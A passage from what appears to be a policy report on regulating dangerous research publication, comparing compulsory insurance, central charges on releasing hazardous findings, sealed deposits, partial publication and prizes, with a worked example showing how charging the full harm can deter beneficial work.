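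In *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, Pielke proposes that governments allow risky pandemic research only if private insurers agree to cover it, perhaps under a global treaty. This would stop laboratories from leaving the public to pay for accidents. But insurers might refuse to cover even reasonably safe research because the market was too small, which would effectively ban it.

### Charging for published knowledge

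Insurance suits accidents better than the misuse of published results, because a court could rarely trace misuse to a particular paper. Farquhar and colleagues warn that such unclear liability might discourage useful research. For misuse, they prefer a central body that estimates the risk in advance and collects a charge, so that it would not have to prove later which paper had caused the harm.

To set a charge on release, the central body would still have to estimate the risk from the information that the research might reveal. Gryphon Scientific's assessment of the bird flu experiments put figures on some of the risks from malicious use, but not on this one. Researchers and politicians would also have reasons to press for a lower or higher estimate, and the body, unlike an insurer, would not lose money if it got the estimate wrong.

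Even with a perfect estimate, a charge can stop useful work. Suppose a release would bring the releaser a private gain of 10 (G) and bring others 60 in benefit (B) and 30 in harm (H). Suppose also that the releaser gives effects on others a tenth of the weight of their own gain (s = 0.1). The table shows the releaser's result under several charges. The release would leave the world 40 better off, so the releaser ought to publish in every case.

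| Payment that depends on release | Releaser's result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 + 0.1 × (60 − 30) = 13 | Publish |
| Charge for all the harm (30) | 13 − 30 = −17 | Withhold |
| Charge for the harm the releaser does not already count (27) | 13 − 27 = −14 | Withhold |
| Charge of 27 and a payment of 54 for the benefit the releaser does not already count | 13 − 27 + 54 = 40 | Publish |

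The charge makes the releaser bear all the harm but leaves them with little of the benefit. Supporters of insurance can answer that public funding already pays researchers for the benefit they bring to others. That works if the decision to pay the charge rests with the funder, who can weigh the full 60 of benefit against it, but not if researchers have already spent the grant and must pay the charge themselves when they publish. Farquhar and colleagues suggest increasing research budgets to compensate for the new costs, but money that researchers receive whether or not they publish would leave the −17 unchanged.

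A smaller charge might work better. In the report's first illustration, the releaser valued a harmful publication at 4 and the harm was 100. Charging a tenth of the harm would reduce the releaser's result to −6 and stop the release. The same rate would reduce the result in the table only from 13 to 10, so the useful work would still be published. A regulator who does not know G, B or s could not be sure of finding such a rate, but these figures show that charging the full harm is not always the safest choice.

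### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who pays | Who verifies, and what | If a rival publishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed deposit or hash | The researcher or an archive, very little | The archive, or anyone who repeats the calculation: the date only | The researcher can reveal the text and claim independent discovery |
| Institution that holds papers | Its funders | Its reviewers: the date, quality and danger of the work | It can release the paper with its original date |
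| Partial publication | The journal and whoever controls access | Peer reviewers, and a body that vets applicants | The published part keeps its credit, but withholding the rest may become pointless |
| Funding condition | The funder, with time from researchers and reviewers | A panel: the plan, before the work begins | The researcher has no protection and may have lost time in review |
| Prize for waiting | A prize fund | Judges who read the withheld work | The researcher keeps the prize only if the rules allow it |
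| Compulsory insurance | The laboratory or its funder | An insurer: mainly the risk of accidents | The laboratory has still paid the premium |
| Central charge | The laboratory or its funder | A public body: the risk of accidents and misuse | The charge may have delayed the researcher without preventing the harm |

Hashes are the easiest of these to adopt because one researcher can start alone and almost nobody has to pay. They also do the least to prevent harm, since a researcher who has proof of priority can still publish the next day. Funding conditions and charges can change what researchers do, but only if the funder or government has authority over them. A laboratory in a country without the charge could publish the same result and take the credit.

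Farquhar and colleagues doubt that many scientists would move abroad to avoid the cost, because they want to work at leading laboratories. They also suggest that top journals agree to require proof of insurance for some kinds of paper, wherever the research took place. A foreign rival who wanted to publish in those journals would then face the same cost. The agreement would have much less effect in AI, where researchers and companies depend less on journals.
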